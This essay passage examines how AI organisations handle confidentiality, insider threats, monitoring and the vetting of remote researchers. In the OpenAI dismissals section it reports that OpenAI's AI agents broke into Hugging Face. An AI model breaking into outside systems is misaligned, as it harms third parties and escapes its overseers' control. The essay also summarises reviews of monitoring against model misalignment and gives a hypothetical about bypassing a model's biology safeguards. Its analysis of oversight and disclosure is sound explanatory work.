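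Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. It did not confirm the contractor's role or the guessed address, which Bloomberg reported.

Anthropic presumably had a contract with the vendor, and the vendor had one with its employee. The other members of the channel had probably signed nothing. Anthropic could end its contract with the vendor, and the vendor could dismiss the employee, but Anthropic would have to rely on laws that apply without a contract, such as those on unauthorised computer access, to act against everyone else.

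Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, a security executive at another company, who thought that thousands of people probably had access across the approved organisations and that a leak was bound to happen. Small individual risks add up across that many people. If, for illustration, 2,000 people have access and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Contracts would therefore have to make each person's risk extremely small to keep the total risk low. Restricting what each contractor's account can reach would reduce the damage from a leak without relying on anyone to keep a promise.

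### When a contract deters

A confidentiality agreement deters someone who weighs up the consequences when

*p × L > G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught and held liable, *L* is the loss if that happens, and *G* is the gain from the breach. The chance *p* is itself a product. Someone has to notice the leak, prove who did it, and get a court's decision to take effect. The figures below are illustrative, and compare an employee near the company's head office with a contractor abroad.

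| | Employee in San Francisco | Contractor in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the company notices | 50% | 50% |
| Chance it can then prove who did it | 50% | 20% |
| Chance a judgment takes effect | 80% | 10% |
| ***p*** | 20% | 1% |
| ***L*** | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| ***p × L*** | $100,000 | $200 |

If a rival offered an employee and a contractor $10,000 each for a training method, the same confidentiality agreement would deter the employee but not the contractor.

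Proving a breach is harder when the researcher works remotely, because the evidence is often on a laptop the company doesn't own, in a country where the company may need a local court's help to examine it. Other people may have had the same file, which can make it harder to show who disclosed it. The company also has to explain to a court what the secret was, and may prefer to drop the case to avoid doing so.

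The organisation's country affects how it can enforce the contract. Kenya registers British money judgments under a reciprocal arrangement that doesn't include the United States, so a London organisation could sue at home and collect in Nairobi. A Californian company would do better with an arbitration clause, since both Kenya and the United States belong to the New York Convention, under which national courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. Neither route will recover any money if the researcher has no savings. For the same reason, writing a million-dollar penalty into the contract adds almost nothing to *L*. Many courts also won't enforce a penalty out of proportion to the organisation's interest.

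Penalties that an organisation can impose without going to court work better. It can withhold part of the fee until the researcher certifies that they no longer have the material, though this is hard on someone who needs the money now. It can also end the collaboration. A researcher who has spent five years building a reputation may fear that much more than a lawsuit, and other organisations might stop working with them too, even on evidence too weak to win in court. An impostor using someone else's name would lose almost nothing this way.

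The condition applies only to people who weigh gains against losses. Someone who emails a file home by mistake isn't trying to gain anything, and a coerced researcher may face a threat far worse than paying damages. People who leak out of conviction can accept a large personal loss. Herbig found that most recent American spies received no payment, which suggests that money is often not what motivates them. For careless people, the agreement serves mainly as instructions, which is a good reason to write it in plain language.

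### The OpenAI dismissals

The year's most public dispute over confidentiality concerned what OpenAI employees told outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR published its report in late August. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

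OpenAI said in its first statement that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Two days later, OpenAI had not disclosed what the information was or who received it (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*).

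The researchers then replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had attributed the dismissal to the way Korbak communicated with METR, without giving further details, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

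On 9 October, OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said that its work requires a high degree of trust and that the three had broken clear policies, but it gave no details.

Outsiders can't settle this from the published statements. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something the permission didn't cover. OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that OpenAI dictated the terms of the Hugging Face audit and allowed data on only one week of the incident. If that is right, an employee answering METR's questions had to keep track of which facts fell within the agreed terms,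 which could be difficult. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the three got this wrong.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, the main official reason was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner says managers cited a separate memo about the company's security as the reason he was dismissed rather than warned. The public account of the case comes mostly from one side.

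An organisation can prevent some of these disputes by writing down who may talk to an evaluator, about what, and who decides unclear cases. OpenAI's November protocols for assessors cover employee discussions and dispute resolution. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme as a whole falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

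### Secrecy and disclosure in the public interest

A confidentiality agreement strict enough to prevent leaks can also prevent researchers from warning others about safety problems. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares, in some cases worth millions of dollars. After press reports, the company apologised, dropped the terms and released former staff from them. It also said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

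The next month, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reprints. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

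US law now gives some protection, but contractors get less of it than employees:

- The *Defend Trade Secrets Act* of 2016 shields any individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an American government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. It covers contractors, and Anthropic's 2024 contract reproduces the rule. An employer that leaves the notice out can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the Act.
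- Under a *Securities and Exchange Commission* rule, nobody may use a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from reporting possible securities violations to the regulator. This also covers contractors, but only for matters such as misleading investors.
- California's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on advanced AI, goes further on subject matter. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Those protections started in 2026, as EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* notes.

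SB 53 as enacted protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though an earlier draft also included contractors and unpaid advisers. The Nairobi researcher would therefore not be protected, even while doing the same work as a protected employee in San Francisco. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, covered independent contractors as well as employees.

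SB 53 also limits who may receive a report. An employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list, so the law wouldn't automatically protect someone who gave METR more than the company had authorised.

A contract can partly fill this gap if the organisation promises not to sue or cut off a contractor who reports a serious danger, in good faith, to a named regulator or an agreed independent lawyer. An organisation that intends to behave well gives up little by promising this, and a worried researcher gets an alternative to posting the file online. The researcher should still get local legal advice, because a promise under Californian law may not protect them from a claim in Kenya.

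### How METR uses evidence it can't publish

An outside reviewer can sometimes inform the public without revealing confidential information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is an example. Anthropic had published a risk report that August with some material removed. METR's reviewers read the internal version but didn't have wider access to the company.

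The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human wishes was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards, partly because examples left out of the public report suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Readers did not see these examples, but they learned that the examples existed, what they were about, and which way they had shifted the reviewers' judgement.

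Anthropic had the right to veto this review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed no conclusions in response to the company, only minor wording and some points of method. This is good evidence about this review but weaker evidence about the arrangement, because outsiders might never learn of a review that a company vetoed.

METR worked under different terms in an early-2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which each company approved the non-public evidence that METR could disclose, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The terms changed again for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

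| METR's work | What the companies could do | What they removed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Approve non-public evidence, but not edit the report | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it |
| Risk report review, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| AI research assessment, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

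The strictest terms led to no redactions and the freer ones to many, probably because METR had more access under the freer terms. For the October review, METR read one document. For the November assessment, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so they had many more secrets to leave out. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

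In November METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR listed important evidence that it could discuss and important evidence that it couldn't. Apollo Research, another evaluator, obtained a comparable right from OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". If a reviewer lacks such a right, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or had to keep quiet.

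A reviewer who reads the private version of a report can also check the public version against it. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one internal indicator. The public wording was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether each of five redactions was justified, without revealing the redacted text.

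Readers still have to trust the reviewer's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that an expert's verdict on hidden evidence can't replace open argument about it, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors, by contrast, apply agreed standards. Some evidence, however, would help an attacker or a competitor if it were published, and in those cases a reviewer's verdict is better than the company's word alone.

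The reviewer also needs enough independence from the company to disagree with it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Access can also influence reviewers, because those who want to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. METR has other clients and a public reputation to protect, but an individual contractor in Nairobi who reviewed the same report would have much less to fall back on and would probably have to accept whatever publication terms the company offered.

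## Monitoring people after they have been given access

A confidentiality agreement deters people only if somebody is likely to notice a breach. Checks at hiring do little to help detect breaches, since most known insiders became disloyal after they joined. Organisations try to detect them with an insider-risk programme, an ongoing process for recording what people with access do, investigating anything unusual and deciding how to respond.

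### From a log entry to a decision

Job adverts give a fair idea of how AI companies organise this work. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, covers several of them. Investigators at OpenAI need experience with four kinds of software: tools that watch for suspicious activity on each laptop, tools that look for sensitive data leaving the company, tools that gather the security logs from every system in one place, and tools that flag people whose behaviour suddenly changes.

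Suppose an organisation has given the Nairobi researcher an account on its unreleased model. The researcher normally sends about 200 questions a day, during Nairobi working hours. One night the account sends 6,000 from an internet address in another country. Monitoring software compares that night's activity with the researcher's activity in previous weeks, and perhaps with that of colleagues doing similar work, and raises an alert.

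An investigator should first look for an ordinary explanation. The researcher may be at a conference and running a big experiment before a deadline, which their supervisor can confirm in minutes. Somebody may also have stolen the password. The log identifies only the account, so a thief or someone trying to get the researcher into trouble would leave the same entries as the researcher. The organisation can suspend the account while it investigates, though an honest researcher would lose a few days' work.

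If the alert still looks serious, several departments normally share the decision. OpenAI expects its senior investigator to work with personnel, legal and IT staff, and with the police where necessary, according to its job advert. Security staff establish what happened. Lawyers decide what the company may search, which is harder when the researcher is covered by another country's privacy law. Personnel staff may know that the researcher has an open grievance, or that other people did the same thing and kept their jobs. The company could remind the researcher of the rules, help them deal with a threat against them, reduce their access or dismiss them.

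When someone leaves, the organisation has to revoke all of their access. A remote researcher has to post their laptop back, rather than hand it over on the last day as an office worker would, and may still have access to shared documents, chat channels and a contractor's systems. Revoking all of this access on the same day is much easier if somebody has kept a list of it since the person started. Some organisations also review what the person copied in their final weeks.

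### What distance hides

How much an organisation can record depends largely on who owns the computer.

| Arrangement | What the organisation can record | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee with a company laptop** | Logins, files opened or copied, programs run, devices plugged in | A phone photographing the screen, or another person in the room |
| **Contractor or fellow with their own laptop** | Activity on the organisation's servers, including questions to a model | What happens to a file after they download it |
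| **Outside evaluator** | Activity under the evaluator's accounts | Who used a shared account, and anything on the evaluator's own network |
| **Informal collaborator** | Shared documents and channels | Almost everything else |

Working in an office adds door records, cameras and colleagues who might ask why someone is in the wrong room. These safeguards also have limits, as the best-documented theft from an AI developer shows.

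### Linwei Ding at Google

On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Justice Department said Ding had stolen more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure to benefit China, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

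According to prosecutors' 2024 indictment, Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying material from its files in May 2022. He pasted it into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Software that looks for particular files leaving the network can miss a copy in a new format. Ding also kept this up for about a year, long enough for the uploads to look like his normal activity.

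Google noticed a later upload, in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned that month. Google found the earlier copying only when it searched his past activity, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. By then the main copying had been over for nearly eight months, so a review of his last 90 days would have missed it.

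Ding was not officially a remote worker, but according to the indictment, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building on days when he was in China, so the door records showed him in the office. A check at hiring probably wouldn't have helped, because the copying began about three years after he joined Google. Checking Chinese company records and investor events while he worked there might have exposed the start-up.

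### The recording device at OpenAI

The second case is still before the courts. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found a recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room about two days after somebody installed it. Office cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to use it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege security staff opened a bag he had left unattended and found a similar device beside his wallet.

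Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. His lawyer says they acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent, IANS reports. Prosecutors say they are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in November, with a trial due in January (凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026)). Prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody.

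Alfozan worked on site, and both the alleged bugging and its discovery depended on that. A remote researcher could record a meeting by putting a phone next to the laptop during a video call, and nobody would find it. Some of his other alleged conduct would have left the same traces had he worked remotely. Bot Mutiny describes questions to an internal tool about meeting rooms, their capacity and calendars. Reuters reported that Alfozan also looked up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Many staff look up meeting rooms for ordinary reasons, so an investigator would have had to connect several searches to notice anything odd.

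It is hard to say whether a better check at hiring would have mattered. Alfozan's LinkedIn profile listed an earlier job at Meta, so his career would have looked ordinary (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI project (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026). Some of the messages may have been sent before he joined OpenAI in July 2025, but a commercial check doesn't cover private messages. A foreign-influence interview might have revealed the contact if he had answered candidly, but discussing a job in one's home country isn't misconduct.

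### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job.

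The warnings didn't concern a particular suspect, remote or otherwise. Better checks at hiring could have reduced how many untrustworthy people had access to the store, but not how much each could read. Such wide access also weakens monitoring, because if everyone may open every project, opening an unrelated one isn't a breach and may not even be unusual. The store's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. After Alfozan's arrest, researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

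OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access rules, and that the shared store doesn't contain model weights. One source told Reuters that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. Such a big shift of staff suggests that managers had come to share at least some of the concern.

### The hiring of former intelligence officers

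The usual figures for AI companies' counterintelligence hiring come from Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company. Reuters compiled them on 12 November 2026, and *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) repeated them two days later. By Revelio's count, Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 so far in 2026. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026.

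These numbers don't measure how many people monitor staff. "Counterintelligence functions" could cover two different Anthropic jobs that 虎嗅网 describes. A threat-intelligence engineer tracks outside hacking groups. An internal-risk investigator handles alerts about staff, looks into outsiders who may be targeting them, and conducts "sensitive interviews". The word 虎嗅网 uses for the Revelio figures can mean recruitment in general, so it is less clear from its report that every post has been filled. The growth is probably real either way, but both companies started from very few people.

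The adverts have also become more demanding. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. Its current advert requires eight years and a US security clearance, and offers $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares. Few people outside government have that background. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, that a former FBI official with nearly 24 years' service runs its corporate security, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for its internal-risk posts.

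Companies are also restricting access to parts of their offices. Constantin describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI, and a building for Meta's Superintelligence Lab that other staff can't enter. If a company keeps its most sensitive work in such spaces, remote researchers can't do that work unless the company makes an exception, which would make the restrictions much less protective.

### What companies have promised about insiders

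Anthropic's public commitment on insiders has become narrower. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. The October 2024 version required Anthropic's next security standard to prevent theft by its own employees, among others. In May 2025, about a week before first applying that standard to a model, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from it, broadly those who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Critics objected that the company had weakened a promise without drawing attention to it. As of February 2026, the standard still excluded sophisticated insiders.

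A company can narrow its promise without weakening its security. Stopping a skilled engineer who works with the weights every day is extremely difficult, and it may be more honest not to promise it. Anthropic has kept hiring investigators, and it told the *Financial Times* in November that it monitors insider risk. Its stock-market filing also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. But the exclusion covered the people best placed to take the weights, and outsiders can't test a general assurance to a newspaper as they could test a published standard.

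### False alarms, privacy and silence

Monitoring repeats an imperfect test every day, so even a very low error rate produces a steady flow of false alarms. Suppose a company monitors 2,000 honest people over 250 working days and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 person-days. That comes to 500 false alarms a year, or two each working day. If each takes half a day to resolve, they occupy one full-time investigator. If the error rate were one in 100, the company would need ten investigators. Even at the lower rate, an honest person has about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming false alarms on different days are independent.

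Monitoring software would probably raise more false alarms about remote researchers than about other staff. A power cut in Nairobi might force a researcher to switch from home broadband to a phone connection, which can look like a change of location. Calls with California also put researchers there online late at night. A new contractor has no past pattern of activity to compare with, and a fellow on a three-month project may leave before the software has learned one. The company can reduce these errors by asking about working hours and travel in advance.

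The loss of privacy is also greater at home. Software that records a whole screen may capture a message from a doctor, and a camera may capture the researcher's children. Lending the researcher a work laptop is better than installing monitoring software on their personal one, but investigators can still end up examining private devices. 虎嗅网, citing foreign media, reports that OpenAI's security staff examined the personal phones of the three safety researchers it later dismissed, and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher.

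Monitoring tools that could catch a researcher leaking to a competitor could also expose one who is preparing a complaint to a regulator. Researchers who know this may be afraid to speak up, although no one seems to have measured how common this fear is at AI companies. A company could reduce the fear by offering a reporting channel that its investigators can't read. It could also require an independent lawyer to approve any search targeting someone who has recently raised a safety concern. Contractors abroad need these protections most, because a company can decline to renew their contracts without giving a reason.

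### The security officers' reply

Many security officers think companies monitor too little. 虎嗅网 reports advice from Michael Evanoff, chief security officer at the security-camera company Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state. He recommends that companies whose work affects national security examine recruits' finances, social ties and online posts, use polygraphs where necessary, and keep checking finances after people join. Repeating the checks makes sense, but polygraphs are the weakest part of his advice, because they are inaccurate and US law forbids most private employers to use them except when investigating a specific loss.

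Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that a spy's approach rarely starts with a request for secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and the signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and persistent questions about sensitive business. These signs may not appear in a company's logs, which is why some officers want to look beyond work. But monitoring employees' private lives closely enough to notice them would be extremely intrusive, and probably illegal in much of Europe.

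Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have instead issued guidance this year, such as avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars, according to IANS's summary of *New York Times* reporting. Some companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad, which would penalise people for being single and male. Senior staff may escape such rules. A security recruiter quoted by 虎嗅网 complains that security teams have no veto and executives do what they like.

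The more encouraging example in the same reporting involved no surveillance of staff. A woman approached a Google AI engineer at a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and told Google's security team, which later said she was most likely a spy. A researcher in Nairobi could report such an approach just as easily, provided they know whom to call and don't expect to lose their contract for being targeted.

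## What a public writing record shows about a researcher

Background checks draw on records that courts, employers and universities keep, and monitoring starts only once somebody has access. The Nairobi researcher can also offer a public record, which is a researcher's dated work published under one name (papers, posts, comments and code), along with other people's responses to it. This researcher's record covers five years, and nearly all of it is from before they asked for access to anything.

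The best argument for using a researcher's public writing is its volume. According to *Experiences and learnings from both sides*, an essay by a founder of the evaluator Apollo Research who has run its hiring, the usual evidence about a job candidate is a CV and 3 to 10 hours of interviews. Someone who posts once a month and comments twice a week leaves 60 posts and more than 500 comments in five years. Many of those comments answer strangers' objections that the author couldn't have foreseen, so they are much harder to rehearse than interview answers.

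### What the record reveals about the five questions

The record is most informative about competence. A reviewer can run the researcher's code to check the published result, and can compare a dated prediction with what happened. Finished work also shows persistence. The Apollo founder imagines two candidates with similar training, one of whom has completed a three-month project with public code, and thinks an employer could judge that candidate far more accurately. Code can also reveal bad habits, such as leaving a working password in a public repository, which an organisation should ask about before giving the researcher a login.

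The most direct evidence of a researcher's discretion is how they have handled a hazardous finding. Suppose they discovered wording that got past a released model's safeguards on biology, told the developer privately, waited for a fix, and then published a post that described the weakness but left out the wording. A reviewer can check the dates, look for anything hazardous the post reveals, and ask the developer what happened. If the researcher had instead posted the working prompt the same evening, that would be equally useful to the reviewer. Either history is better evidence than an interview answer because the researcher had a real choice and an audience to impress.

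But such evidence is scarce, because most researchers never find anything dangerous, and those who find something and tell nobody leave no trace. The organisation can ask the researcher for a private example. It can also check whose unpublished drafts the researcher has read, since a paper's acknowledgements often list the people who commented on it. It should be wary of an author who keeps hinting at secrets they can't share, because the hints reveal something about those secrets.

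A reviewer can learn about a researcher's honesty, and perhaps their carelessness, from the corrections they publish. A researcher who adds "I was wrong about this" to a popular post has accepted some embarrassment to keep readers from being misled. They may also be quicker to admit that they emailed a file to the wrong address, though this is a guess about character that nobody seems to have tested. Such admissions matter because unintentional breaches are more common than deliberate ones.

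The record makes it harder for one person to impersonate another, though it can't establish a legal name. Someone who has argued with the researcher for years may notice on a call if the applicant doesn't remember the arguments. Reviewers can also compare the timestamps of posts with the claimed location, although many honest people post late at night.

Public writing shows little about a researcher's loyalty, because anyone can write that they want AI to be safe. It can reveal a conflict between the researcher's views and the job's security requirements more easily than it can rule one out. If the researcher has argued for years that companies should publish all model weights, the organisation should ask how they would treat an unreleased model. They may have a good answer, and if the organisation rejected people for stating such views, applicants would only learn to hide them.

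A researcher's vulnerability to pressure is just as hard to see, and public writing can increase it. An employer who reads a post about a sick parent or a lost grant can infer that the researcher may be short of money, and so can anyone looking for someone to bribe.

### When a signal separates honest people from dishonest ones

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an employer can learn from a signal that has no value in itself. In his model, workers know their own ability but employers don't. Workers can take a course, which able workers find easier. If the extra pay is worth the effort for able workers but not for less able ones, only able workers take the course. Employers can then rely on the certificate as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing.

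For trust, the condition is

*c*<sub>T</sub> < *B* < *c*<sub>U</sub>

where *B* is the benefit of being believed, *c*<sub>T</sub> is the cost of the signal to a trustworthy person, and *c*<sub>U</sub> is its cost to an untrustworthy one. If both costs are below *B*, everyone sends the signal and it carries no information.

Public writing doesn't obviously meet this condition, because a clever thief can write as easily as a clever honest person. It can do so only if the honest person gets more out of writing, apart from access. Five hours a week for five years is 1,300 hours, or $39,000 at $30 an hour. An honest researcher learns from the writing, makes friends and would have done most of it anyway, so the net cost might be only $5,000. For someone who wants only access, the net cost is the full $39,000. If access is worth $20,000 to each of them, only the honest researcher will write.

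These figures are invented, but $39,000 would be a trivial expense for an intelligence service that wants a training method worth millions. Spence's model therefore supports using a long record to screen out opportunists who want a salary or a quick sale, but it gives little reason to think that a long record screens out a well-funded infiltrator.

Some parts of a writing record are harder for untrustworthy people to fake than others. Holding back a striking result is decent evidence that a researcher wouldn't leak for attention, since an attention-seeker would want to publish it. It isn't good evidence against spying, because a spy would happily give up the attention.

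### A good name as something to lose

A second theory concerns what happens after the organisation grants access. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson modelled a firm that faces a series of possible competitors, who don't know whether it is the type that always fights. Even a firm that would rather share the market fights the early entrants, because a reputation for fighting deters later ones. It may stop fighting near the end of the series, when few rivals are left to deter.

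By the same logic, an opportunist will keep secrets only until they could gain more by revealing them than their good reputation is worth.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a confidentiality agreement didn't deter a contractor in Nairobi from selling a training method for $10,000, because a court judgment was unlikely to take effect. But exposure could damage the contractor's reputation without a court judgment. Suppose that reputation brings in $20,000 a year in fellowships and contracts, and exposure would end all of this income. Suppose also that the contractor values $1.10 a year from now the same as $1 today. As before, assume the company has a 10% chance of noticing the leak and proving who did it.

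| How long the good name would keep paying | Its value today | Expected loss from leaking | Does $10,000 tempt an opportunist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | $200,000 | $20,000 | No |
| 10 more years | $123,000 | $12,300 | No |
| 5 more years | $76,000 | $7,600 | Yes |
| 1 more year | $18,000 | $1,800 | Yes |

A reputation can therefore deter someone a contract can't, provided they expect to need that reputation for a long time. It has less effect on a researcher who is about to leave the field, and none if a buyer offers $1 million.

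If a good name gives opportunists a reason to behave, then opportunists and honest people will both have clean histories, and the organisation can't tell them apart by those histories. Forum writing also rarely gives its author access to anything worth stealing, so five years without a leak is weak evidence that someone can be trusted with secrets. The record mainly gives the organisation a reason to expect good behaviour while the stakes stay modest.

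### What forum karma measures

Many AI safety researchers publish on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to better reasoning, where readers vote on posts and comments. LessWrong asks readers to use an upvote to mean "I want to see more of this". An author's karma is the sum of the points on everything they have written. Reading 60 posts takes days, so a busy manager may look at karma instead.

LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users with more karma, because it wants people who have earned the community's respect and trust to have more influence. According to the site's *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth one point from a newcomer, six from a user with 1,000 karma, ten at 25,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000, so one established reader can add as much to a post's score as ten newcomers. A user with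 2,000 karma can also delete other people's comments on their own front-page posts.

Karma is a running total, so it rewards volume. An author can reach 2,000 points with ten widely admired posts or with 500 comments that earned four points each. Karma also reflects a mix of clarity, usefulness, humour and agreement with the site's regular users. LessWrong has partly addressed the last by adding a separate agreement vote on comments. A reviewer could look for comments with high karma and low agreement, which readers valued despite disagreeing with them.

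Karma is a particularly poor guide to discretion, because a researcher can earn it by posting an alarming finding but not by deciding to withhold one.

Membership of the Alignment Forum, a more selective site run by the same team, depends on how people judge an author's work. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a set of Alignment Forum answers updated in 2021, puts membership at about 50 to 100. Members can post without review and promote other people's writing to the site. Working in the field professionally isn't enough to get in. The administrators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited by someone's work. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?*, an administrator describes going through a person's comments and asking whether they would reliably promote similar content.

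This is a better test of competence than a points total, because experts have read the work. The Alignment Forum also says that the power to promote content "requires significant trust", but it means trust in a member's taste, which has little bearing on security vetting. An administrator can remove a bad post in seconds, but nobody can retrieve a biological test result from someone who has read it.

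### How employers and funders use writing

AI safety employers pay attention to public work. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, tells candidates to put interesting independent research, a "thoughtful blog post" or open-source code at the top of their resume. The Apollo founder recalls being approached several times about jobs and projects, almost always by someone who mentioned one of the founder's public posts.

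Posts seem to matter most for getting noticed. When choosing whom to hire, employers prefer work they have set themselves. Open Philanthropy's *Our approach to recruiting a strong team* describes a process built around paid work tests, which candidates typically take before any interview. In a comment on the Apollo founder's essay, a mentor at MATS, a research training programme, wrote that a 10-hour task reveals far more than a CV. The mentor accepts many applicants who look mediocre on paper and rejects some who look good.

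These employers and mentors describe how they judge ability, and none of them offers a blog post as grounds for access to sensitive material. Anthropic's privacy notices list three pre-employment checks, and reading a candidate's posts is not one of them. Managers may still privately give writing some weight when they decide whom to trust with a secret. If they do, they are treating evidence of competence as evidence of discretion and loyalty.

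### What AI did to written applications

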